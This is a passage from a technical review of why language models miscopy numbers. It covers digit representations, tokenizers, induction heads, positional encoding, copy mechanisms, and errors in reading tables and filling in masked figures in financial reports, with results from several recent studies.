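A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Levy and Geva also tried changing the digits in the model's internal representation. They gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and turned the tens digit halfway round its circle, which should change the answer from 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on which digit they changed, and came close in about half. A random replacement would succeed 0.1% of the time. The model therefore uses these circles,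 but it probably represents the number in other ways as well.

If a model stores the digits of 833 separately, a small disturbance can change one digit and leave the others alone, giving 823 or 633. If it stored 833 as a single quantity, a small disturbance would produce a nearby value such as 831 or 834. Llama's errors fit separate storage. When it added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit, and often this was not the last digit. It was also no more accurate at comparing numbers that differed in the hundreds place than numbers that differed in the units place, with error rates of 8% and 6%.

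Nobody has shown that copying goes wrong in the same way, but if it does, a revenue figure of $1,348.2 million could become $1,148.2 million. The result has the right length and four of its five digits are correct, but it is about 15% too low.

Levy and Geva's results suggest that such errors have a cause other than the tokenizer. Llama 3 has a single token for every number up to 999, so its tokenizer did not split any of the numbers in these sums, yet the model still made single-digit errors. Mistral, which reads one digit at a time, has similar circles.

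Research on Fourier features gives a similar picture of the embeddings themselves. A Fourier transform breaks a signal into repeating waves. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, applied one to the embeddings $e(n)$ of the numbers from 0 to 999:

$$P(T) = \frac{1}{1000}\left\|\sum_{n=0}^{999}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T} - i\sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)e(n)\right\|^2$$

Here $T$ is the period of the wave and $P(T)$ is its strength. A large $P(10)$ means that part of the embedding repeats every ten numbers, as the last digit does. Every language model examined, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, had peaks in $P(T)$ at periods of 2, 5 and 10.

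The peaks alone prove little, because counts of how often each number occurs in text have them too. A stricter test is whether a simple classifier can read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 on embeddings from a transformer with 300 million parameters. It scored no better than chance on embeddings from an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text, although the LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

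Fu and colleagues then replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same. The transformer's peaks remained, but its score fell to chance. This suggests that models learn about digits from the words and other numbers around each number. The tokenizer also has some influence. Models trained only on addition learned usable digit information when sums spanned several tokens, but when each sum was a single token, they did so only with some training algorithms.

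### Replacing the number tokens

Developers could represent numbers differently from other text. xVal, a method from 2023, uses one token for all numbers and multiplies its embedding by the number's value, so the model receives almost identical inputs for 1,348.2 and 1,348.3. That suits scientific measurements, but a financial summary has to reproduce the exact digits. Singh and Strouse point out that xVal works only when the output is purely numerical, which rules out sentences containing figures.

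Fourier number embeddings (FoNE) give a model a built-in way to encode a number as a set of waves with different frequencies, so a single token can represent all its digits. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) argues that FoNE and xVal both have fundamental shortcomings that make them ineffective. It proposes BitTokens, which store a number in the binary format that computers use for decimals.

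Abacus embeddings keep ordinary digits but add a signal for each digit's place within its number, so the model doesn't have to count places. Ni reports that combining them with a design that runs the same layers repeatedly lets models trained on 20-digit sums handle 100-digit ones.

Most of these methods require training a new model. Ni's survey describes a pretrained-model constraint, in which changes that help a model trained from scratch are often useless or impossible in an existing model. The existing model's parameters have adapted to the old tokens. Switching it to xVal, for example, would mean replacing the parts that read and write every number, and Ni compares the effort to training the model again.

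Yang, Hu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B extra training on number tasks, and it matched or beat GPT-4o on several of them. When they also changed its tokenizer, number format or positional encoding (which marks each token's position), it did worse than with the extra training alone, in every setting they tried.

*Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* (2026) similarly found that none of three complete alternatives to a standard tokenizer offered a better combination of arithmetic and general language ability. One transferred an existing model's abilities to a version that groups digits differently, another used special number encodings, and the third used models that read raw bytes.

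### Does the cut matter for copying?

Almost all of this evidence concerns arithmetic, which has different requirements from copying. To copy 1234567, a model has to write the tokens 123, 456 and 7 in that order. It can do this without working out that 123 counts ten-thousands, so an awkward split does no harm if the source and the output are split the same way.

Longer tokens could reduce errors, because the model has fewer tokens to get right. If a model chose the wrong token once in a thousand times, it would miscopy a seven-digit number 0.3% of the time when the number was split into three tokens and 0.7% of the time when it was split into seven single digits. The error rate per token may differ between the two schemes, so this example shows only that single-digit tokens aren't necessarily safer.

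Reformatting a number can change its tokens. If the source has 1234567 and the summary has 1,234,567, the digit tokens change from 123, 456 and 7 to 1, 234 and 567. None of the original tokens is reused, so the model has to use information about which digits each one contains.

Singh and Strouse indirectly tested whether regrouping digits causes copying errors. They had GPT-3.5 repeat each addition problem with commas before answering it, and its accuracy rose almost to the level it reached when the problem already had commas. One miscopied digit would normally spoil the sum, so the model must have regrouped nearly all the numbers correctly. This is the most direct evidence available, and it is reassuring, especially for a model from 2023.

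Singh and Strouse also noticed that when they put separators in unusual places, as in 830,208,0, the model sometimes added zeros to the end of a number, apparently to complete the last group. This changes the number without any warning, and it depends on how the digits are grouped. But they saw it while reading a few examples and gave no rate, and the strange format could have caused the error regardless of the tokenizer.

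In the translation test by Wisniewski and colleagues, even the two best systems copied mixed letter-and-digit codes less reliably than phone numbers. Tokenizers tend to cut these codes irregularly, which could explain the gap, but the systems may also have tried to translate the letters. The test did not separate the two explanations.

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often miscopied long, repetitive strings. Some of these strings contained only two kinds of token, so awkward token splits are unlikely to explain the errors in them. The researchers attribute the failures to positional encoding.

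Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SepSeq*, asked models to copy lists of decimal numbers exactly, and the success rate fell to 14% for lists of more than 256 numbers. A tokenizer splits a number the same way in a long list as in a short one, so splitting alone cannot explain the drop on longer lists. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) also varies length and repetition, but uses letters instead of digits. None of these three experiments compares tokenizers.

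Training the same model on the same data with different number tokens would settle the question for arithmetic. Singh and Strouse describe this experiment and its main difficulty, which is that three-digit tokens fit the same text into fewer tokens, so two models cannot match in both the amount of text and the amount of computation.

A small copying experiment would be easy to run. Baeumel and colleagues already have models that read numbers in one tokenization scheme and write them in another. If those models repeated one number instead of adding two, any difference in accuracy between the four designs would come from how they split the number.

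## Why do models miscopy numbers that are in front of them?

To copy a number, a model has to find the right place in the source again for every token it writes. Researchers have proposed two explanations for copying errors. One is that digits are so hard to predict from the surrounding text that nothing corrects an error. The other is that the model finds its place by matching the text it has just written, and loses its place when that text appears more than once in the source.

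### Copying one token at a time

Each layer of a transformer runs the attention calculation several times in parallel, and each of these parallel units is an attention head. Training turns some of them into induction heads, which copy by finding an earlier match for the current context and predicting what followed it. Suppose a text contains A and then B, and later A appears again. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how a model predicts that B comes next:

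1. In an early layer, a head at each position attends to the previous token and adds information about it to the current position. The position of B now carries the information that A came before it.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second A compares its query with the keys of earlier positions. The key at B matches, because B came after an A.
3. The induction head passes on the content of that position, which raises B's score as the next token.

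This takes two layers because B and the second A share no information until the early head links them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports that induction heads appear abruptly during training, just as models become much better at learning from their prompts.

In the invented annual report from earlier, a model might have written "In 2024 revenue reached $1," and need the token 348. An induction head that matches only the comma finds two candidates, because the table contains both 1,284.6 and 1,348.2. Matching the 1 as well doesn't help because both figures begin with it, so the model has to use the year to choose between them. Once it has written 348, the remaining tokens are easy to copy, because 348 occurs only once in the table. The risk of a copying error is therefore greatest at the first token where two similar figures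 differ.

### A route for tokens and a route for meaning

Induction heads of this kind copy whatever token comes next, whether or not it means anything. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four open models with about seven or eight billion parameters each and found that they also have heads that copy the meaning of whole words.

Researchers looked for attention heads that copy whole words by using words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They showed a model a random sequence of tokens twice, with the word after the first copy, and recorded each head's output at the end of the second copy, where the word would come next. They then inserted that output into a prompt whose first half contained different tokens. If this raised the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead, the head was probably carrying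 the whole word. To find heads that copy single tokens, they replaced the words with random tokens and measured only the probability of the next token.

The two searches found mostly different heads. Token induction heads attend to the next token to copy, while concept induction heads attend to the end of the next word. Feucht and colleagues then disabled each set by replacing its outputs with average values, and tested the models on lists of ten items. The results for Llama 2 7B were:

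| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copy English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translate words, or give synonyms or antonyms | Unaffected | Accuracy falls |

The model could still copy English words after either change, because either route can do it. The separation was less clear in the other models, especially Pythia 6.9B, which had far less training.

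With 32 token heads disabled, the models began to paraphrase text they should have copied. Given a sentence that began "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", Llama 2 7B wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines". The models also rewrote a short piece of code instead of copying it, and only Llama 3 8B's version did the same thing as the original. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a patient may read CANARY as "parrot".

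A follow-up, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025), supports the division of labour. Within the same model, it used the concept heads to extract relations of meaning, such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, and the token heads to extract relations of form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) similarly distinguishes between recovering which entity a prompt mentions and reproducing its exact name.

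A revenue figure such as 1,348.2 has little meaning that would help a model recover its exact digits, so the model probably depends on the token route alone to copy it. A model can also copy an ordinary word through the concept route, so if the token route fails, it may still produce the right word or a synonym. For the revenue figure, the concept route might at best preserve a rough size, such as "about 1.3 billion". Numbers that work almost like words, such as 1945 or 747, may be exceptions.

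All this is an inference, because Feucht and colleagues tested words, random tokens and code but not digit strings. Researchers could test it by replacing the ten words in the list task with ten revenue figures or ten famous years and disabling the token heads as before. If the model still copied the years correctly but not the revenue figures, that would be good evidence that most numbers lack the second route.

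### When nothing corrects a wrong digit

The first explanation for miscopying is what Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call low redundancy in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*. They point out that grammar, meaning and general knowledge all limit which word can come next, but almost nothing limits the next digit in a list of arbitrary decimals. If one digit is wrong, the surrounding digits give no sign of the error.

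Context could make words much easier to copy correctly than numbers. Suppose the copying heads favour the right token over a wrong one by only 3 to 2. If grammar and meaning independently favour the right token by 100 to 1, the combined odds are 150 to 1, and a model sampling at temperature 1 is wrong about 0.7% of the time. If the token is a group of digits and the context favours neither candidate, the odds stay at 3 to 2 and the model is wrong 40% of the time.

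Even a very low error rate adds up over a long list. If a model copies each number correctly with probability $q$, and errors are independent, the probability that it copies all $N$ numbers correctly is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = q^N$$

A model that copies each number with 99.9% accuracy will get all of them right about 90% of the time when there are 100 numbers and about 61% of the time when there are 500. At 99% accuracy, those rates drop to 37% and less than 1%.

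Haque and colleagues tested this in January 2026 on 11 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model received a list of decimals such as 56745205.12641613782888039275 and had to write a computer program containing all of them. A number counted as copied only if its exact string appeared in the program. Each model made about 200 attempts at each list length:

| Numbers in the list | Average share copied exactly | Perfect attempts |
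| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63.5% | 41% |
| 300 | 15.7% | 0% |
| 500 | 7.1% | 0% |

The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, copied every list of 100 numbers perfectly, but on average it correctly copied only 74% of the numbers in lists of 300 and 36% in lists of 500.

These results are worse than independent errors would produce. If $q$ were fixed, longer lists would produce fewer perfect attempts, but the average share of numbers copied would stay the same. Haque and colleagues conclude that accuracy per number falls as the list grows.

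The errors also cluster in the lists of 100. For the models that copied nearly all the numbers but made some errors, the average share copied gives the rate of perfect attempts that independent errors would produce:

| Model | Average share copied | Perfect attempts if errors were independent | Perfect attempts observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.85% | 86% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.69% | 73% | 94.5% |
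| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.67% | 72% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 97.38% | 7% | 94.5% |

Only Llama 3.3 70B comes close to the prediction. DeepSeek-R1 70B got almost every list completely right but failed badly on the remaining few, which looks more like the model stopped doing the task than like it got occasional digits wrong.

Many failures on longer lists were also of this kind. In 45% of attempts at 300 numbers and 57% of attempts at 500, the output looked like a program but contained none of the expected numbers. Haque and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and concise may discourage them from writing out long, repetitive lists.

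Truncation may explain much of the rest. In its best attempts, gpt-oss-120b copied 269 numbers from a list of 300 and 271 from a list of 500. Such similar totals suggest a fixed limit on output length or on how much of the prompt the model could read. Haque and colleagues also suspect an output limit, but lacked the output lengths needed to confirm it.

The test counts omissions, cut-off lists and altered digits together, although only altered digits silently change a value. It also has no prose control, such as asking the same models to write out 500 unrelated words, so the results don't show that numbers are harder to copy than words. The test didn't include any leading proprietary models.

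### When the same text occurs twice

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, found that GPT-3 copied up to 80 random digits almost perfectly but could not reliably copy more than 30 repetitions of the same digit. If low redundancy caused these errors, random digits should be the hardest to copy and repeated digits the easiest, since each repeated digit is easy to guess from the one before.

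They also trained a smaller model, T5, to copy short numbers. Its rare errors on seven-digit numbers came from skipping or duplicating part of a repeated pattern. In one case the source contained 6 0 6 0 6 5 and the model wrote 6 0 6 5. An induction head could easily cause this error. After the model has written 6 0 6, the last two digits, 0 6, match two places in the source. A 0 follows the first and a 5 follows the second, and the model copied the 5.

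Leading models have the same weakness with longer inputs. In June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested copying on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus. One task was to copy strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols that used only two different symbols. In some strings, one symbol was much more common than the other. Others were self-similar, built by starting with one symbol and repeatedly joining two copies of the string with a random symbol between them.

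In the other task, which was closer to everyday work, the models had to turn 200 to 500 simulated measurements, such as the positions of a swinging pendulum, into a list that a computer program could read. The values had two decimal places and repeated in cycles of two to ten. In both tasks, a copy counted as correct only if every symbol or value was right. Every model became less accurate on both tasks as the input grew, and accuracy often fell well below 50%.

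A further experiment kept the length at 1,000 symbols and varied only the repetition. Wen and colleagues took a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 symbols, repeated it to fill the string, and then changed each symbol with probability $p$. For a block of length $m$, the expected share of undamaged blocks is

$$(1-p)^m$$

For example, when blocks are four symbols long, changing 2% of the symbols leaves 92% of the blocks intact, while changing 20% leaves 41% intact. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus all copied less accurately when more blocks were intact, regardless of block length.

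This is the most direct test of the two explanations. The random changes made the strings easier to copy because they gave the models more distinctive places to match. If low redundancy caused the errors, the changes should have made copying harder, since they make a string less predictable. However, the strings are much more repetitive than most real data. Wen and colleagues also ran Gemini with little reasoning and turned reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen, so the results may understate what these models can do.

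*Copying Under Repetition*, from October 2026, reports the same contrast with letters. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 were given strings of 30 to 3,000 letters to copy. They copied random letters almost flawlessly, but often wrote too many or too few letters when the strings contained long runs of one letter. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 once produced 79,984 characters. It also gave 112 empty answers across the experiment, none of them for random strings.

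Copying a string of identical letters tests whether a model stops at the right point, because the next letter is always obvious. The paper proves that in some simplified transformers, adding another identical token to a long enough run doesn't change the next prediction. If such a model copies the whole run correctly, it will therefore keep writing the same letter. The proof doesn't cover the positional encoding that most current models use, but small models with that encoding also failed on such strings.

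### Copying by position

A person copying a string of identical digits would count them. A model could do something similar by working out that it is writing the 50th symbol, then fetching the 50th symbol of the source. This is difficult because the distance back to that symbol depends on the length of the string. The model has to look back about 100 places if the string has 100 symbols, and about 500 if it has 500.

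Most current models use rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. This lets attention easily favour a token at a fixed distance, but not one whose distance changes with every input. Wen and colleagues proved that no one-layer transformer with this kind of encoding can copy every string of up to five symbols, even when there are only two possible symbols. A two-layer transformer can copy much longer strings, so current models are deep enough in principle, and the problem seems to lie in what they learn.

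Small models trained to copy only strings in which every symbol was equally likely copied new ones perfectly, but did poorly when one symbol was much more common, as expected if they were matching recent text. Wen and colleagues also examined the attention in a two-layer model trained on more varied strings. Some early heads attended to the markers around the string, which would help with copying by position, and others matched nearby text. When the model made an error, its final layer attended to the right symbol but also to wrong ones nearby, at regular intervals.

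Their proposed remedy, 2D-RoPE, treats text as a grid and gives each token a row number and a column number. The row number is the count of line breaks before the token, and the column number is the count of tokens between the last line break and the token.

If the source is on one line and the copy is on the next, each symbol is directly below its original. The model can fetch it from the same column of the previous row, or from a column a fixed distance away, however long the string is. Wen and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text and then on copying strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. They tested the models on strings up to eight times as long:

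| Strings and encoding | 1,000 symbols | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One symbol more common, RoPE | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% |
| One symbol more common, 2D-RoPE | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 61.8% |
| Self-similar, RoPE | 21.6% | 8.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Self-similar, 2D-RoPE | 100% | 98.1% | 92.6% | 87.3% |

The new encoding did not reduce the model's average score on tests of common-sense reasoning. The training on copying does not by itself explain the improvement, because the RoPE models had it too, and it also failed to fix the problem in Qwen3-8B, a larger existing model.

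2D-RoPE would help most when a model copies a long list onto a new line. A figure in the middle of a summary doesn't share a fixed column with its source, so 2D-RoPE has no obvious advantage there. Wen and colleagues developed another version that learns where rows begin instead of relying on line breaks, but it still assumes that the output repeats the input in order.

*Copying Under Repetition* takes a different approach, recording each token's distance from the start of the string. Small models stored this distance as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13, which together identify every distance below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005. The models trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters and remained almost perfect up to 5,000. At 5,008 letters, their accuracy on random strings fell to 0.35%. This collapse just past the predicted limit is strong evidence that they were copying by position.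 However, the test supplied the correct preceding text at every step, so the models never had to recover from their own errors.

### Adding a copy mechanism

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, changed how the model chooses its output. An ordinary model scores every token in its vocabulary, even when the right one is already in the prompt. A copy-paste model has an extra component, called a copy-paste head, that scores earlier positions in the text and can select the token at one of them. It combines the two sets of probabilities:

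$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{vocabulary}}(v) + \lambda \sum_{\tau:\,x_\tau = v} \alpha(\tau)$$

Here $\alpha(\tau)$ is the copy-paste head's weight on position $\tau$, and the sum covers every position that holds token $v$. The model sets $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 at each step. The higher $\lambda$ is, the more the model favors copying over choosing from the vocabulary as usual.

Godey and Artzi trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with and without this component. In one test, they gave the models a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it, so that a model could predict the second half by copying the first. The copy-paste versions with full or partly full attention copied almost perfectly at every length tested. The ordinary versions got worse as the sequences grew. With 1,024 tokens to repeat, the ordinary full-attention model did worse than it would have by giving every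 token in the vocabulary equal probability.

Godey and Artzi attribute that failure to the final layer, which converts a fairly small internal state into scores for a very large vocabulary. During training, corrections pass back through this layer, which lost more than 99% of the correction signal in their smallest model. The copy-paste head gives the corrections another path, and most of its benefit disappeared when Godey and Artzi blocked that path. Ambiguous matching is an unlikely cause of the failure, because random tokens from a large vocabulary rarely repeat.

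They also hid a seven-digit number in filler text of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens and asked the models to retrieve it:

| Attention in the model | Ordinary model | Copy-paste model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every layer can attend to the whole text | 49.7% | 54.8% |
| Some layers can attend to the whole text | 58.2% | 83.6% |
| Each layer can attend only to the nearest 256 tokens | 14.3% | 99.4% |

The large improvement in the last row shows that a copy mechanism can retrieve an exact number from far outside the range of ordinary attention. But the text contained only one number to find. With several similar numbers, the copy-paste head could still point to the wrong one. It also selects each token separately, so it could join the start of 1,284.6 to the end of 1,348.2 and produce 1,284.2, a figure that isn't in the source even though all its tokens are.

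Godey and Artzi also found fewer induction heads in their copy-paste models (four) than in ordinary ones (13 to 15) on short random sequences. They have not tried the method on models larger than 1.7 billion parameters. The improvement could be much smaller in leading models, which already copy random strings well.

### Which explanation fits which numbers

The evidence favours different explanations for different kinds of number:

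| Kind of number | Most likely cause of errors | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single figure with no similar figures nearby | Neither, since models usually copy it correctly | Good for leading models, but mostly from random letters |
| Hundreds of unrelated long decimals | Low redundancy, along with truncated and abandoned lists | Weak, because the transcription test counts all failures together |
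| Repeating measurements or long runs of one digit | Ambiguous matching | Strong |
| Figures that share a format and their first digits | Ambiguous matching | Indirect, because none of the copying tests isolates this case |

Ambiguous matching explains more of the failures in leading models than low redundancy does, since those models copy thousands of random letters almost perfectly. But the strings that cause the worst failures are rare in ordinary documents. A figure such as $1,000,000,000 has only nine zeros in a row, and GPT-3 could copy 30 repeated digits.

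Long lists of random decimals may also become ambiguous, which makes the transcription test harder to interpret. If a tokenizer splits digits into groups of three, each number in that test contains eight full groups. A list of 100 numbers has 800 groups, fewer than the thousand possible, but a list of 500 has 4,000, so each possible group occurs four times on average. One token then usually matches several places in the list, although two consecutive tokens would nearly always match only one. Wrong digits in the longer lists could therefore have either cause.

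The type of error could help separate these explanations. Low redundancy should produce isolated wrong digits, with the rest of the list intact. Ambiguous matching should produce correct digits in the wrong place, such as a skipped entry, a duplicated one, or a figure that begins as one number and ends as another. Haque and colleagues could look for these patterns in their existing outputs, because they know which numbers each program should contain.

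In an ordinary summary, the two causes probably work together. Words also produce ambiguous matches. "The" may occur a hundred times in a report, each time followed by a different word, but grammar and meaning rule out nearly all of those words. If a table contains both $1,284 and $1,348, and the model has written "revenue reached $1,", then 284 and 348 both match the table and fit the sentence, so the wording doesn't help correct a wrong choice.

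## What makes tables harder than sentences?

A sentence such as "Revenue was $1,348.2 million in 2024" keeps the value, unit, scale and year within about a dozen tokens. In a table, the value is in a cell, the year is at the top of the column, the name is at the start of the row, and the unit may appear only in a caption. A model that describes the table has to collect these pieces, so it can copy every digit correctly and still match a value with the wrong name, year or unit.

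### Flattening a table

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, so software first has to flatten the table, usually by writing its rows one after another as text. The invented firm's table becomes:

```
| | 2023 | 2024 | Change | Revenue ($ million) | 1,284.6 | 1,348.2 | +4.95% |
```

*Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) defines this order formally: the headers come first, then each row from left to right. If the table has $m$ columns, counting the column of row labels, the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ occupies place

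$$im + j$$

in the sequence. Its header occupies place $j$. The cell therefore comes $im$ places after its header, but only $j-1$ places after its row label.

In the line above, the 2024 revenue comes four places after "2024" and two places after "Revenue". In a financial statement with thirty rows and the same columns, the last 2024 figure comes 120 places after its header, with the column's 29 other figures in between. Each 2024 figure is right next to the 2023 figure for the same item.

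This arrangement leads to wrong-cell errors. A model might read the wrong column and report a firm's 2023 revenue as its 2024 revenue, or read the wrong row and report the firm's 2024 costs as its 2024 revenue.

Scale errors occur when the unit is stated outside the cell. Many financial statements give it once, in a caption such as "in millions, except per share data". If the model copies the cell exactly and ignores the caption, it writes "$1,348.2", which has the right digits but is a million times too small. Applying "in millions" to every cell is also wrong, because it would turn earnings of $2.15 per share into $2.15 million per share.

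*NeedleInATable* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that models do link cells along rows and columns when they read a table. In one pattern, attention fell on cells in the same column, at regular intervals along the sequence. In another, it fell on nearby cells in the same row, especially the row label. A model needs both links to find the right cell.

### The same table in different layouts

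If flattening causes wrong-cell errors, changing a table's layout without changing its contents should change which errors a model makes. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, using artificial tables of 256 cells. They gave the model a value in one column and asked for the six-digit number in another column of the same row.

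They wrote each table in two ways: row by row with all the headers at the start, and column by column with each header directly before its values. They also varied the shape from 64 rows and 4 columns to 4 rows and 64 columns. The differences in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Lead of column-by-column over row-by-row | 64 rows, 4 columns | 16 rows, 16 columns | 4 rows, 64 columns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
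| Qwen Coder 3B | −42.3 | −1.3 | +39.3 |
| Qwen 3B | −51.7 | −6.0 | +35.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −54.0 | +17.7 | +59.0 |

Row-by-row text worked much better for tall tables, and column-by-column text worked much better for wide ones.

The errors changed in the same way. When Qwen Coder read the widest tables row by row, it chose a cell from the correct row 69% of the time but from the correct column only 4% of the time. Picking cells at random would give 25% and 1.6%. When it read the tallest tables column by column, it chose the correct column 77% of the time and the correct row 7% of the time.

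At least 95% of the answers contained a number that was in the table, including most of the wrong answers. The models could copy a six-digit number accurately but often chose the wrong one. This is good evidence that selecting a cell and copying it are separate problems, at least in small models.

Distance from the header probably isn't the main cause. When a table is written out row by row, the average distance between a cell and its header rises only from 130 cells in the tallest table to 160 in the widest, while the number of columns the model has to tell apart rises from 4 to 64.

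Accuracy also depends on whether each header is next to its values. In a separate set of tables, it was 36.4% for column-by-column text with the headers in place, but 6% when all the headers came at the start.

One result seems to conflict with these findings. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) tested whether a model could find the one column, among up to 60 others, that contained the answer and copy from it. The model was almost always right, however many columns there were. But the prompt included solved examples in which that column matched the answer, so the model could have found the column by comparing values, without using the header. A person who asks for last year's revenue doesn't usually supply such examples.

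Larger models also have trouble finding cells. Wang and colleagues asked models for individual cells in 750 tables, either by position ("the 3rd row and 4th column") or through a question about the contents. GPT-4o found 26% of the cells by position and 68.3% through questions. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, found 65.9% and 81%. Models therefore seem to rely more on the words in headers and labels than on position in the grid. That is a weakness in financial tables, where headers may differ by a single digit, such as 2023 and 2024.

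GPT-4o's result of 68.3% is hard to interpret because GPT-4o also wrote the questions, and Wang and colleagues kept only those it then answered correctly. Its later errors could be partly due to a different prompt or table format.

Swapping rows and columns lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about simple tables only slightly, from 61.5% to 60.3%. Table size mattered more. When Wang and colleagues cut tables to fixed sizes from 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 cells, models did worse on the larger ones. The models were better at finding cells in the first and last rows than in the middle.

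The markup used to write a table matters less than its size and layout. Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, gave five models the same tables and questions in six formats:

| Format | Exact answers | Correct numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LTEM (their own extension of Markdown) | 81.3% | 94.3% |
| HTML | 81.2% | 94.5% |
| MultiMarkdown | 81.0% | 94.6% |
| Markdown | 81.0% | 94.5% |
| CSV (values separated by commas) | 80.8% | 94.0% |
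| LaTeX | 77.7% | 93.3% |

Only LaTeX did noticeably worse, partly because it led to more unusable answers. But Kim and colleagues kept only questions that two small models could already answer, so the test may have left out the cases where format matters most.

Accuracy also fell when tables had merged cells or several levels of headers, but those tables were larger too. Tables with ordinary headers averaged about 6 rows and 3 columns, while those with several levels averaged about 9 rows and 7 columns, so the test can't separate the effect of structure from that of size.

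*OfficeQA Pro* (2026) found similarly modest differences between table formats in a test of research on office documents. Seven of the 11 AI agents tested gave more correct answers with HTML tables than with a form of Markdown, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown.

Older models were more sensitive to a table's format. *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes tests in which accuracy fell by up to 20% when researchers reordered the input or left out the markers between its parts. In *MMTU*, Xing, He and colleagues (2025) found that newer models depend less on the format. These models still had difficulty with large tables and with shuffled rows or columns, even though shuffling shouldn't change the answer.

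These experiments show that the layout of a table affects accuracy, but they don't measure how much harder tables are than prose, because none of them presents the same facts in ordinary sentences. Testing a sentence version of each table would allow that comparison.

### When the input is already broken

Researchers studied computer-generated descriptions of tables long before chatbots. In 2017, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush published RotoWire, a dataset that pairs statistics from basketball games with written reports. Systems trained on it produced the reports that Thomson and Reiter annotated. These systems had to choose which of many statistics to mention, so they could make errors in selection as well as in reading or counting.

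ToTTo, which Parikh and colleagues published in 2020, removes much of the selection problem. Its tables come from Wikipedia, and the cells that the description should cover are marked. Software then flattens the marked cells, with their headers and the page title, into one line. If someone marks the wrong cells, the model's input lacks the facts needed for the description.

Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024), in *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, investigated how often input problems led to factual errors in text generated from ToTTo's tables about politics. In one table, Eleanor Holmes Norton won an election with 90% of the vote and Sprague Simonds received 7.54%. The input included both names and Simonds's percentage, but not Norton's. Llama 2 13B wrote that Norton had won with 7.54% and invented 22.38% for Simonds. With the missing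 cells added, the model gave both percentages correctly.

Other tables packed several facts into one cell. A cell about the 2014 Senate election in Alaska listed four candidates, each with a party and a percentage. T5-base, an older model, wrote that Dan Sullivan had beaten Mark Begich by 45.8% to 3.7%. But 45.8% was Begich's share, and 3.7% was a third candidate's. This resembles a wrong-cell error, except that all the figures came from the same cell.

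Sundararajan and colleagues corrected such inputs by hand and compared the factual errors before and after:

| Model | Reduction in factual errors |
| --- | --- |
| T5-base | 62% |
| T5-large | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52% |
| Llama 2 13B | 76% |

The errors include wrong names and words as well as wrong numbers. The results also overstate how much correcting inputs would help in general, because the researchers worked on inputs that had already caused problems. They tested the Llama models on only 40 examples, chosen for their difficulty. Some corrections also made the task easier, for example by removing the minor candidates. Even so, a large share of these errors originated in the input, and a better model couldn't have recovered Norton's 90% from an input that left it out.

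### Masked numbers in annual reports

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to longer financial documents. They hid numbers in the annual reports of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and asked 16 models to restore them. For each hidden number, they gave the models the sentence around it, the sentences before and after, and all the tables (19 on average) from the section in which managers discuss the year's results.

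The numbers required four kinds of reasoning:

- **Direct lookup:** the number is in one cell, such as revenue in 2024.
- **Comparative calculation:** the model compares one measure across periods or categories, such as the growth in revenue from 2023 to 2024.
- **Bivariate calculation:** the model combines two measures, such as profit divided by revenue.
- **Multivariate calculation:** the model needs three or more measures, or several steps.

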